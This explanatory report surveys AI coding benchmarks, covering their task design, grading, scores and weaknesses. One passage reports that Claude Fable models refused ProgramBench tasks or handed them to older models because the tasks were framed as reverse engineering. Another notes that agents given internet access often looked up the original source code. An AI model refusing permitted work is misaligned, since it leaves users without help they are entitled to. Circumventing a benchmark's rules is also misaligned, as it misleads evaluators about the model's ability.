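By late 2026, the best agents' remaining errors were mostly in details. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 17 tasks in six languages. Each task gives the agent a product description and an exact list of the functions or commands the program must offer, and there is no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold solved 15 of the 17, taking about 15 minutes and costing less than $5 per task on average.

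Of 306 runs, 134 succeeded and 172 failed. The hidden tests gave a complete result for 121 of the failed runs. Of those 121, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 got no credit for one task on which it passed 387 of 388 tests.

One specification shows how easily this can happen. It describes a reader for the TOML configuration format that lets the caller supply a function for handling decimal numbers. The reader must not pass whole numbers to that function. If the function returns a dictionary or a list, the reader must raise a particular kind of error, not the one it uses for an invalid file. A programmer could use such a library for years without encountering the last rule, but an agent that overlooks it fails the whole task, just as it would if its library could not read decimals at all.

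Many of the projects are well known, and the team chose the first 11 tasks from projects that models had very likely seen in training. The team replaced the projects' names, but a model can still recognise them. Scores on less familiar projects would probably be lower.

The scaffold mattered more here than it did for Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code and 14 in OpenCode. Some of these differences could be luck, since there was only one run per task. On the YAML task, Astra failed 2 of 507 tests in Codex and none in OpenCode, so it was able to follow the rule it broke in Codex.

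The other 51 failed runs never got a complete test result. Twenty-eight hit the two-hour limit, and 19 ended without the file that Yang and colleagues require as a sign that the work is ready to grade. All 19 came from Step 5 Preview, Seed 2.1 Turbo, Hy4 Preview and Qwen3.8 Max. None came from an OpenAI or Anthropic model, although GPT-5 had lost most of its runs in a similar way a year earlier.

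## Building a web application from a one-page description: Vibe Code Bench

Only someone who understands software could write the specifications in NL2Repo-Bench and E2E-SWE. Most people who want an application can only describe it in a few paragraphs and leave the rest to the model, a practice known as "vibe coding". In November 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, released Vibe Code Bench to measure how well this works. In each task, the model must build a complete web application from a description of less than a page. A separate AI agent tests the application by clicking through it in a browser. In March 2026 the best model passed 61.8% of these tests, and by November the best score on the same version of the benchmark was 93.8%.

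### What the agent starts with

The 100 applications in *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) consist of 24 personal tools, such as a habit tracker, 45 products someone might start a business with, such as an app for finding parking, and 31 internal business tools, such as one for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted each description and its tests. Two product managers then edited them and checked that the description stated or clearly implied everything the tests would require. The published scores come from 50 of the applications, and the other 50 are for validation.

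The agent works alone for up to five hours in a modified version of OpenHands, with a terminal and a browser. It also gets working copies of common web services. Supabase provides a database, user accounts and file storage. Stripe takes card payments in a test mode where no money moves, and MailHog catches outgoing email so the agent can read it. Of the 100 applications, 28 need payments, email or both.

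Along with the description, the agent reads several pages of standing instructions. They explain how the application must start, list the steps for taking a payment, and require the agent to use Supabase and React (a common toolkit for building web pages). The team imposed one set of tools because applications built in many different ways were too hard to grade consistently. The agent therefore makes few of the technical choices that a greenfield task normally involves, but it still decides how the pages fit together, what the database stores and what every button does.

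*Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) reports that the team revised these instructions until every frontier model it tried could build a minimal application using each of the services. A low score is therefore unlikely to result from a service that no model could use.

### Zeeter, from description to grade

One of the applications is Zeeter, a small social network described in roughly 300 words. Members sign up with a username, email and password, and publish text posts of up to 280 characters. They can follow each other, like posts and comment on them, and they are notified when someone follows them or likes or comments on their posts. The feed has a search box and can show posts by "Newest" or "Trending". Guests can only read public posts.

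To build this, the agent needs database tables for members, posts, follows, likes, comments and notifications, along with rules about who may change each row. It has to write the pages, connect them to the database, and package everything so that one command starts the application on another machine.

Grading begins with that command. If the application doesn't start, it scores zero. Otherwise, a browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 works through a fixed list of workflows, which are short scripts of what a user might do. It opens a fresh browser for each one and has up to 100 actions to complete it. The 100 applications have 964 workflows in total, made up of 10,131 substeps. Zeeter has ten workflows with 80 substeps.

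In one Zeeter workflow, the browser agent signs up as a first member, publishes a post and signs out. It then signs up as a second member, opens the first member's profile, likes the post, comments on it and checks that the comment appears. Finally, it signs back in as the first member and checks that the notifications page shows both the like and the comment. The agent marks each of the workflow's 11 substeps as passed or failed.

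A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps pass. An application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications.

The 90% rule is stricter for short workflows than for long ones. Seven of Zeeter's ten workflows have fewer than ten substeps, so a single failure fails them. A workflow with 11 substeps can have one failure and still pass. Suppose an agent builds a notifications page that opens but is always empty. The workflow above and the one for following a member both have 11 substeps and check for a notification only in the last one, so both pass with 10 out of 11. No other workflow tests notifications, so Zeeter could score 100% even though notifications, one of its five main features, don't work.

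The description also says that members can edit and delete only their own posts. The matching workflow uses a single account and only edits and deletes that account's own post, so an application that let any member delete any post would pass. Browser tests of this kind are good at showing that a feature works when used as intended, but they often miss actions that the application should have blocked.

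### The scores of March 2026

The table shows ten of the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested. The figure after ± is the standard error.

| Model | Workflows passed | Cost per application | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% ± 4.7 | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% ± 4.4 | $8.69 | 21 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% ± 5.1 | $17.75 | 83 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% ± 4.6 | $5.91 | 26 min |
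| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% ± 4.6 | $4.15 | 32 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% ± 4.3 | $3.83 | 20 min |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% ± 4.0 | $40.27 | 224 min |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.5% ± 3.3 | $0.88 | 43 min |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% ± 3.0 | $2.20 | 51 min |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.1% ± 2.1 | $2.47 | 56 min |

The top two models are effectively tied on quality, because the gap between them is smaller than either one's standard error. Opus 4.6 was much faster and somewhat cheaper. GLM-5 was the most expensive model in the test because its runs were extremely long.

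The models' scores differed far more here than on bug fixing. MiniMax M2.5 was within 2.8 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench but 42.7 points behind it on Vibe Code Bench. *ViBench* (2026), another benchmark of whole applications, found the same pattern. Open-weight models that did well on SWE-bench failed completely on up to 40% of its applications.

These percentages count workflows, not finished applications. Among the top five models, only 8.8% of applications passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. Among the bottom five, 73.2% passed none. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in having fewer applications that scored zero.

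The conference page for the paper by Tran and colleagues gives the best score as 58% in its one-line summary but 61.8% in the abstract. The lower figure matches Opus 4.6's 57.6%, so the summary was probably written before the team added GPT-5.3-Codex. The summary also overstates the result by describing it as the share of development tasks that models complete, when it is the share of workflows passed.

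Applications that needed outside services were much harder to build. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71.3% of workflows on applications that needed neither email nor payments, but only 29.6% on those that needed both. Opus 4.6 dropped less, from 63.6% to 41.6%. Only seven of the 50 test applications needed both, so the comparison between the two models is weak, but the average across all 16 models also fell by more than half.

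### Why so many applications scored zero

Vals AI's leaderboard page, *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), lists common problems that its staff found by reading transcripts of the runs. Many began before the agent had built any features. Most models got the commands for installing extra libraries wrong on the first try. The best models corrected the commands on the second or third try, while the worst wasted much of the session on them.

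Networking caused subtler failures. The part of a web application that runs in the user's browser needs the address of the database, and the build process writes that address into the code. Agents often supplied the address through a setting that takes effect only when the finished application starts, which is too late. The pages can then load normally, but nothing that needs the database works. All ten Zeeter workflows begin by signing up a new member, so this mistake would make all of them fail.

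In some runs, the agent kept changing files until the time limit and left the application broken. Krishnan describes GPT-5 using up its five hours by running a command that prints new log entries forever, or by setting a very long wait. The team added a warning when 30 minutes remained, so that agents could stop adding features and prepare a working version. Many agents instead submitted too early, calling the "finish" tool with plenty of time left, although the instructions made clear that they could not change anything afterwards.

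Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows in applications that did start. In 46.7% of them, the agent had left out a feature in the description. Another 20.4% involved signing up, logging in or getting the right role. In 14.8%, the application blocked something it should have allowed, most often because of a badly written database rule. For example, a rule meant to stop members from changing each other's posts might also stop them from saving their own. Only 1.9% involved wrong data or faulty logic behind the pages. That figure may be low partly because a browser agent can detect such faults only when they appear on the screen.

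### Does testing its own work make a model better?

Agents can open their application in a browser while they build it, click around and fix what doesn't work. Tran and colleagues found that models that did this more often scored higher. Across the 16 models, the number of browser calls per application had a correlation of 0.72 with the score, which stayed the same after they controlled for how long each model worked. The number of file edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09).

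With only 16 models, the 95% range for the correlation is about 0.35 to 0.9. The correlation also doesn't show that testing caused the higher scores. A capable model gets its application running sooner and can then test it in the browser, while a model still having trouble with installation has little to test. Three of the weaker models (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) could use the browser but couldn't see images of the pages, which made testing less useful to them.

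The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex has a similar problem. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to self-testing. But GPT-5.2 also ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2-Codex ran at "high", and it worked more than twice as long, so any of these differences could have raised its score.

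A proper test would give the same model the same tasks and change only how much it checks its work. Vibe Code Bench ran a similar test on 20 applications by removing the models' ability to see images. Scores fell for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly changed for Opus 4.6. Checking probably helps, since many of the fatal mistakes are obvious to anyone who opens the application and tries to sign up, but it is unknown how much of the 0.72 comes from checking.

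### How reliable is the browser agent?

Vals AI first considered ordinary automatic tests. Krishnan explains that these only work if the names and structure of the code are known in advance, and specifying them in the description would have made it unlike anything a real user writes. Human testers were too slow and expensive. Even the browser agent costs $10 to $20 per application, which is often more than it costs to build the application.

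To check the grading, three people and four models marked the same substeps in 18 applications, with two of the three people testing each application. Tran and colleagues report that agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 31.8%, between GPT-5.2 and one of the people, to 93.6%, between the other two people. The grader that produced the scores was not in either of these pairs.

| Pair of graders | Agreement on substeps |
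|---|---|
| Two people | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the grader in use) and a person | 86.0% to 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person | 86.0% to 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | 83.7% to 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 and a person | 31.8% to 48.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 therefore agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them less often than a coin toss would. A grader that gave up early and failed nearly everything would produce results like GPT-5.2's. Its low cost of $0.09 per workflow, against $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, fits that explanation.

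When the browser agent and a person disagree, the agent is sometimes right. Krishnan reports that it was often more persistent than people at finding a feature, and correctly passed steps that a person had failed. The tests also contain mistakes. One Zeeter workflow tells the grader to sign out of the first member's account when the grader is signed in as the second. Most graders would work out what to do, but a very literal one might fail the step.

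A Claude model grading other Claude models might also favour them. The March results show no sign of a large bias, since an OpenAI model came first.

Chance affects scores more during building than during grading. Three models each built six applications five times, and the browser agent separately graded one set of builds five times. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the five gradings of the same builds averaged 37.6%, with a standard error of one point, while its fresh builds averaged 19.4%, so the regraded set was evidently a lucky one. Averaging over 50 applications smooths out much of this luck, but it fully affects anyone who asks a model for a single application.

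### From 0.4% to 94% on the same version

Version 1.1 came out in February 2026 with clearer descriptions and a better browser agent, and Vals AI reran all the models from scratch. The Vals AI leaderboard of 11 November 2026 still uses that version, the same OpenHands scaffold and the same 90% rule, so the scores below are directly comparable.

| Model | Released | Workflows passed | Cost per application |
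|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 0.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 20.1% | $1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 22.6% | $6.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 14.3% | $6.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 20.6% | $32.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 53.5% | $17.75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 61.8% | $11.91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 93.8% | $22.13 |

Scores rose by about 61 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.3-Codex, and more than half of the gain came between November 2025 and February 2026. The best models of August to November 2025 all passed between 20% and 25% of workflows, but GPT-5.2 then passed more than half. Higher spending might explain part of OpenAI's jump, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 53.5% at $8.28 per application, while Opus 4.5 had scored 20.6% at four times the price.

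The scoring helps explain the sudden rise. An agent that builds every feature but can't connect to the database gets no credit. Once a model can reliably get past installation, networking and login, it starts to earn credit for all the features it could already write. Scores can therefore rise more abruptly than the underlying skill.

By November 2026, seven of the models on Vals AI's leaderboard scored above 90%, and the differences among their scores mean little. Cost varied far more. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $22.13 per application and took 41 minutes, while Muse Ember scored 83.7% at a cost of $0.05 and took under three minutes. Muse Ember's score was 22 points above the best score in March, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Still, no model consistently delivered applications that passed every test.

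The scaffold still affected results. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands and 58.2% in OpenAI's own Codex, though it cost much less to run in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in Claude Code (55.8%) than in OpenHands (51.5%).

### What a page leaves unsaid

The Zeeter description doesn't define "Trending" or specify what happens to the comments on a deleted post, how members regain access after forgetting a password, or whether they can block someone who harasses them. A developer would ask about some of these and settle the rest from experience. In Vibe Code Bench the agent can't ask anyone, and the product managers removed tests that depended on unstated choices. A high score therefore means that the agent built what the description specified, though the person who wrote it might have wanted something else.

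In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that have to ask for the requirements in conversation. They took 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, wrote a full specification for each, and cut it down to a vague request of around 280 tokens. The request leaves out slightly more than 20 requirements on average. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The user may answer only from a prepared list of the missing requirements, and each answer covers at most three of them, so the agent has enough questions to recover them all. Hidden tests then check what the program does.

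| Model | Hidden requirements found | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

Even the best agents found only about 70% of what they needed to know and passed fewer than 40% of the tests. No model passed every test on more than 13 of 480 projects. The projects are mostly libraries and tools, and some of the originals are very large, so the scores don't transfer directly to small web applications.

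Missing information was only part of the difficulty. On the 50 smallest projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents the vague request with every available answer attached. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full specification, which contains the same requirements in a coherent order. More questions didn't always help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of tests with eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, although it found more requirements each time. The drop between 16 and 24 questions is small and could be chance.

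Ready-made tests helped much more. When Peng and colleagues put a few example tests in GLM-5.1's workspace, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it found slightly fewer of the hidden requirements when it had the test files. But the files showed the exact format of the input and output, and the agent could run the tests after each change. The experiment is more direct evidence than the 0.72 correlation for the claim that checks during the build improve the result, although some of the gain may have come from knowing the format.

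Someone writing a one-page description of an application could do something similar by adding a few concrete examples, such as "if two people try to book the last seat, the second one sees an error".

### Copies of commercial products

Most of Vibe Code Bench's applications are small, and a browser agent tests them one user at a time, whereas real business software must handle many users at once. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, includes five in which the agent builds a copy of a commercial product. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) extends these five tasks to 12, covering products such as Calendly (appointment booking), Shopify (online shops), Notion (shared documents) and Figma (design).

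These specifications are much more detailed than a one-page description. They define exactly how other programs can send requests to the application, but leave its internal design to the agent. Half of the score comes from automatic tests that send these requests, and half from an agent that uses the application on the screen. Experts first built a working version of each product, which had to score 100% on both halves in three separate gradings. This rules out impossible tasks.

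The table shows the results next to the same models' scores on version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench. The two benchmarks use different scaffolds and scoring rules, so the models' rankings are more informative than their scores.

| Model | Vibe Code Bench | Product copies, overall | Direct requests | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5% | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 73% | 78% | 67% |
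| Grok 4.5 | 69.0% | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.7% | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1% | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.0% | 27% | 33% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Vibe Code Bench but far worse than Sol on the product copies, so success with a small application doesn't guarantee success with a large one.

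The two halves of the grading caught different faults. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, a program for managing customers, passed about 85% of the direct tests but only 14% of the browser tests, because users had no way to reach many of the features. GPT-5.6 Sol's applications sometimes showed a change as successful but stored it wrongly or not at all. A browser test can miss this fault if it never returns to check the data.

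Many of the worst faults appear only when two things happen at the same time. Suppose a shop has one item left and two customers check out together. If the application checks the stock for the second order before it has updated the stock for the first, it finds one item in stock both times and confirms both orders. The usual remedy is to make the database finish one purchase before it begins the next. Of the 24 Shopify copies that the eight models built, 22 sold the last item twice, and 16 of the 24 Calendly copies let two people book the same slot. Vibe Code Bench's workflows wouldn't reveal either fault, because they involve only one customer at a time.

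Eighteen of the Calendly copies also let users book an appointment during the hour that the clocks skip in spring. Twenty-three of the 24 Notion copies accepted invalid input such as malformed dates.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models build the standard parts of a product reliably and struggle with the logic that makes it useful. Their main chart overstates this contrast because it compares the group of tests that models handled best in each product with the group they handled worst. Some gap would appear even if the difficulty had nothing to do with the product's core logic. For Zapier and HubSpot, models scored 0% on both the worst group and the interface tests, so a broken interface may have been the cause. The oversold items and double bookings are stronger evidence, because the specifications required apps to handle these cases correctly and even the better models often got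 them wrong.

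## Rebuilding a program from its behaviour: ProgramBench

Running a working copy of a program can settle many questions that a one-page description leaves open. In May 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on this idea. (This is a different Yang from the one who worked on Zero2Repo.) Agents get a finished program and its user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They have no source code or internet connection. They choose the language and design, and write the build script themselves.

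ProgramBench tested nine models on 200 programs, and none of the models fully rebuilt any of them. About a week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to fully rebuild one. Some critics argue that part of the benchmark is impossible, because some tests check behaviour that an agent has no reasonable way to discover.

### How cmatrix became a task

The 200 programs come from open-source projects, nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++. A compiler turns source code in these languages into a file that the computer can run, so the team can provide the program without its source code. The projects range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. The programs include everyday command-line tools as well as the SQLite database, the PHP language and the video software FFmpeg.

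One of the easier projects is cmatrix, a C program that fills the screen with falling text like that in the film *The Matrix*. To turn a project into a task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first compiles it. The agent, which can read the source code at this stage, then writes tests by running the program with many inputs and recording the results. A test for cmatrix might check that the rebuilt program gives the same error message as the original when the user chooses an unsupported text colour.

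As it works, the agent measures line coverage, the share of the source code that runs during the tests, and writes more tests to cover the rest. An automatic checker flags weak tests, such as those that only require the program to finish without an error. Finally, the team discards any test that the original program ever fails or that a dummy program passes.

This process produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth came from the projects' own test suites. In one test, the compression tool zstd must accept a file of compressed random data, then detect the damage after the test changes a single byte.

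In a sample of 100 projects, the new tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was much lower for some large programs. The tests for doxygen, which generates documentation from source code, ran only 13% of its code. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a blog post about rerunning part of the benchmark, lists doxygen among the C programs that most models did well on. Because the tests don't run the other 87% of doxygen's code, a high score is little evidence of how well a model reproduced the rest of the program.

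An agent rebuilding cmatrix starts with the compiled program and its documentation. It can run the program but can't read the file, so it can't decompile it (translate it back into source code). It typically begins with the help text, tries the options listed there and compares the results with those of its own version. Yang and colleagues liken this to questioning a product manager about what should happen in each case. The program always shows the exact behaviour, but only for the cases the agent thinks to try. Giving agents internet access made the results unreliable, because the agents often looked up the original source code and automated judges disagreed about which runs had cheated.

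### The first results

All nine models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold in which the model works only through the command line. Each run could last up to six hours and 1,000 steps. Every model scored zero on the main measure, full resolution, so the table shows the share of programs on which each model passed at least 95% of the tests, and its average test pass rate.

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average test pass rate | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
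|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 38.3% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 36.6% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | 89 | $0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 30.0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 16.9% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 15.9% | 15 | $0.03 |

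Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 are effectively tied, since they differ by one program out of 200 and Opus 4.6 had the slightly higher average.

Models tended to come closest on small command-line tools such as nnn (a file manager), fzf (which filters a list as the user types) and gron (which makes structured data easier to search). They came nowhere near rebuilding FFmpeg, PHP or the typesetting program typst. Opus 4.7 passed an average of 73.8% of the tests on the 28 programs the team rated easy and 25.0% on the 29 it rated hard. The ratings depend only on the amount of code and the number of outside libraries.

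The limits on time and steps had little effect, since agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 usually wrote almost all of its code in a single step and submitted soon after. In nearly 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. The Claude models alternated between running the original program and writing code. About 23% of Opus 4.7's actions involved running or inspecting the original.

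Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of model calls in a run and its test pass rate, and concluded that extra calls don't reliably improve the result. But a difficult program may both take more calls and get a lower score, which would hide any benefit from the extra work. Comparing the same model at different levels of effort is a better test of whether extra work helps.

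### GPT-5.5 solves the first task

On 12 May 2026, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the cmatrix task at both the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other.

BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* describes how the attempts differed. At the default setting, GPT-5.5 made mistakes handling colour options and reading input, and the run cost $1.04. At the "high" setting, it first tried more than 40 combinations of options over ten rounds. It then wrote a complete version in C, made five small corrections and passed every test. That run took 34 model calls and cost $3.17.

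ProgramBench's leaderboard, in *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026), shows how much the setting mattered across all 200 programs. The scores are as of 11 May 2026.

| Model and reasoning effort | Fully resolved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5, default | 0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, xhigh | 0% | 4.5% |
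| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0% | 3.0% |

Raising the effort increased the number of programs on which GPT-5.5 scored above the 95% mark from three to 27. The original nine models all ran at their developers' default settings, so their scores probably understated what they could do. GPT-5.5 still fully resolved only one program at "xhigh". At the same setting, it fully resolved 46.1% of the tasks in E2E-SWE, which are based on projects of similar size but come with complete specifications and far fewer tests.

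GPT-5.5 is several releases old by December 2026, and current models would very likely do better. Later scores are easy to misread if they are quoted without their measure. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists full resolution and the 95% measure as separate benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 leads the first with 0.5% and the second with 13.5%.

Scores for Anthropic's Fable models are also hard to interpret because these models sometimes refuse a request or pass it to an older model for safety reasons. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so its score there would largely reflect the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The fallbacks probably happened because the instructions call the task reverse engineering, which is also a common step in looking for security flaws.

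Fallbacks to other models can change a score substantially. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI allowed Fable 5.1 to fall back on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. On SRE Bench, a different benchmark, 74% of tasks used a fallback, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. A ProgramBench score for a Fable model is therefore hard to interpret without the fallback rate.

### Can an agent discover everything the tests check?

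The agent that writes the tests can read the source code, but the agent that rebuilds the program can't. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical blog post, argues that this makes some tasks practically unsolvable. Its extreme example is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone types a secret phrase. The test-writing agent would find the phrase in the code and could write a test for it, but the rebuilding agent would almost certainly never try it.

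One example in the post is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequence data. Its tests use two commands, including `kfreq`, that aren't in the documentation given to the rebuilding agent. According to the post, the agent that wrote the tests knew these commands were undocumented.

Yang and colleagues had already argued that every task is solvable, because each test checks something the original program does consistently and the agent can run that program with any input. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no tests of undocumented options or commands. They looked separately for tests that depend on details such as how a program rounds numbers. Five programs seemed at risk, including a calculator and a tool for simulating molecules, but the team inspected them and found no such tests.

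The first argument shows only that a solution exists. There are about 12 million possible five-letter lowercase commands. An agent trying a thousand per second would need more than three hours to try them all, and would first need a reason to suspect that a hidden five-letter command existed. Six-letter commands would take another three and a half days. Yang and colleagues regard finding obscure behaviour as part of the challenge. That is reasonable for an unusual combination of documented options, but finding a command with no clue to its existence depends mostly on luck or memory.

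Because seqtk is public, a model may remember its code from training. The instructions forbid agents from relying on anything except the program and its documentation, but nobody can stop a model from remembering, so an agent could pass a test for `kfreq` without investigating the program carefully.

The audit found zero cases, but the seqtk example shows that it evidently missed at least one. If seqtk were the only affected program, a perfect agent could still resolve 199 of the 200. Nobody has published a reliable count of the affected tasks, so the maximum achievable score is unknown.

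Hidden commands also can't explain most of the early failures. The median run passed only 32% of its tests, and about 18% of runs passed fewer than 5%, so agents were getting ordinary, documented behaviour wrong. The objection matters more for the 26 programs on which GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests but not all. A program with 770 tests can have up to 38 failures at that level, and these could be ordinary bugs or behaviour the agent had no reasonable way to find. Comparing the failed tests with the documentation would help distinguish them.

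Readers of the post raised other doubts. One noticed that the benchmark ignored 79 tests for one program, about 10% of the total, because the original program failed them. The filter is meant to remove such tests, so this is less worrying than it sounds, but it does show that the test-writing agent made many mistakes. Another reader asked how well people would do. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, but they estimate that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months.

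The post suggests giving more weight to important behaviour and letting agents see some of the tests. It also proposes checking whether software that depends on the program still works with the rebuilt version. This would show whether a fault matters in practice, but few small tools have much software that depends on them.

### Rebuilding in a different language

To see whether models were reproducing remembered code, Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark but required each program to be written in a different language from the original. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse. All three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the remaining models scored about the same as before.

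ProgramBench's website cites the lack of a drastic change as evidence that memorised source code has little effect on the scores. This evidence is limited because GPT-5.4 had already written 79% of its programs in Python, while the originals were almost all in Rust, Go, C or C++. The new rule therefore changed nothing for most of its runs, and the model's improvement may come from chance or the changed instructions.

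The Opus models usually chose Rust or Go, so the rule affected them more. Their scores could have dropped because they could no longer copy remembered code, or because they had to use a language that suited the program less well. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. It can also miss recall when a model writes what it remembers as new code, as can the measure of overlapping code in E2E-SWE.

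The results show that agents can often reproduce a program's behaviour without using its original language. Even when free to choose, they used a different language in half of all runs. Python was the most common choice at 36%, and its share rose to 51% under the new rule.

### Shorter programs with fewer, longer functions

To compare the agents' code with the originals, Yang and colleagues examined the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests, since those programs did roughly the same job. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15. Agents also tended to put all their files in the main folder instead of using subfolders.

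Programmers normally divide code into functions, each of which does one job. The agents wrote far fewer of them, and theirs were longer.

| Model | Functions in the original (median) | Functions in the rebuilt program (median) | Average length in the original | Average length in the rebuilt program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 lines | 29 lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 lines | 35 lines |
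| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 lines | 42 lines |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 lines | 26 lines |

The numbers for the originals differ because each model reached the 75% mark on a different set of programs.

Shorter code isn't necessarily worse. Python often needs fewer lines than C for the same job, and the difference in length was largest for programs originally written in C or C++. Some rebuilt programs were also shorter because they were incomplete. A program could fail up to a quarter of the tests and still be included in the comparison, and it could leave out anything the tests didn't check.

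The structure matters more when someone has to change the program later. Suppose a tool reads three file formats in a single long function. A programmer adding a fourth has to understand the whole function and may break the other three. With a separate function for each format, most of the existing code can stay as it is.

ProgramBench doesn't test this. An agent gets the same score whether its code is well organised or all in one file, and it never has to add a feature afterwards. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said that a score of 80% would mean something even if every program were a single Python file, but that "we can ask more out of the models".

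## A C compiler written by sixteen Claude agents

Each ProgramBench run gave one agent up to six hours. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published the results of a much larger experiment, in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust and, with some help from an existing compiler, could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini's account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, puts the cost at just under $20,000.

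### What a compiler does

A compiler turns source code into processor instructions in several steps. Suppose a program contains the line `total = price * 2 + tax`. The compiler splits the line into names, numbers and symbols, and arranges them in a tree that puts the multiplication before the addition. It then converts the tree into a simpler internal form, where it can optimise the code, for example by replacing the multiplication by two with a faster operation. Finally, it picks instructions for a particular type of processor. An assembler encodes those instructions as bytes, and a linker joins the separately compiled files into one program.

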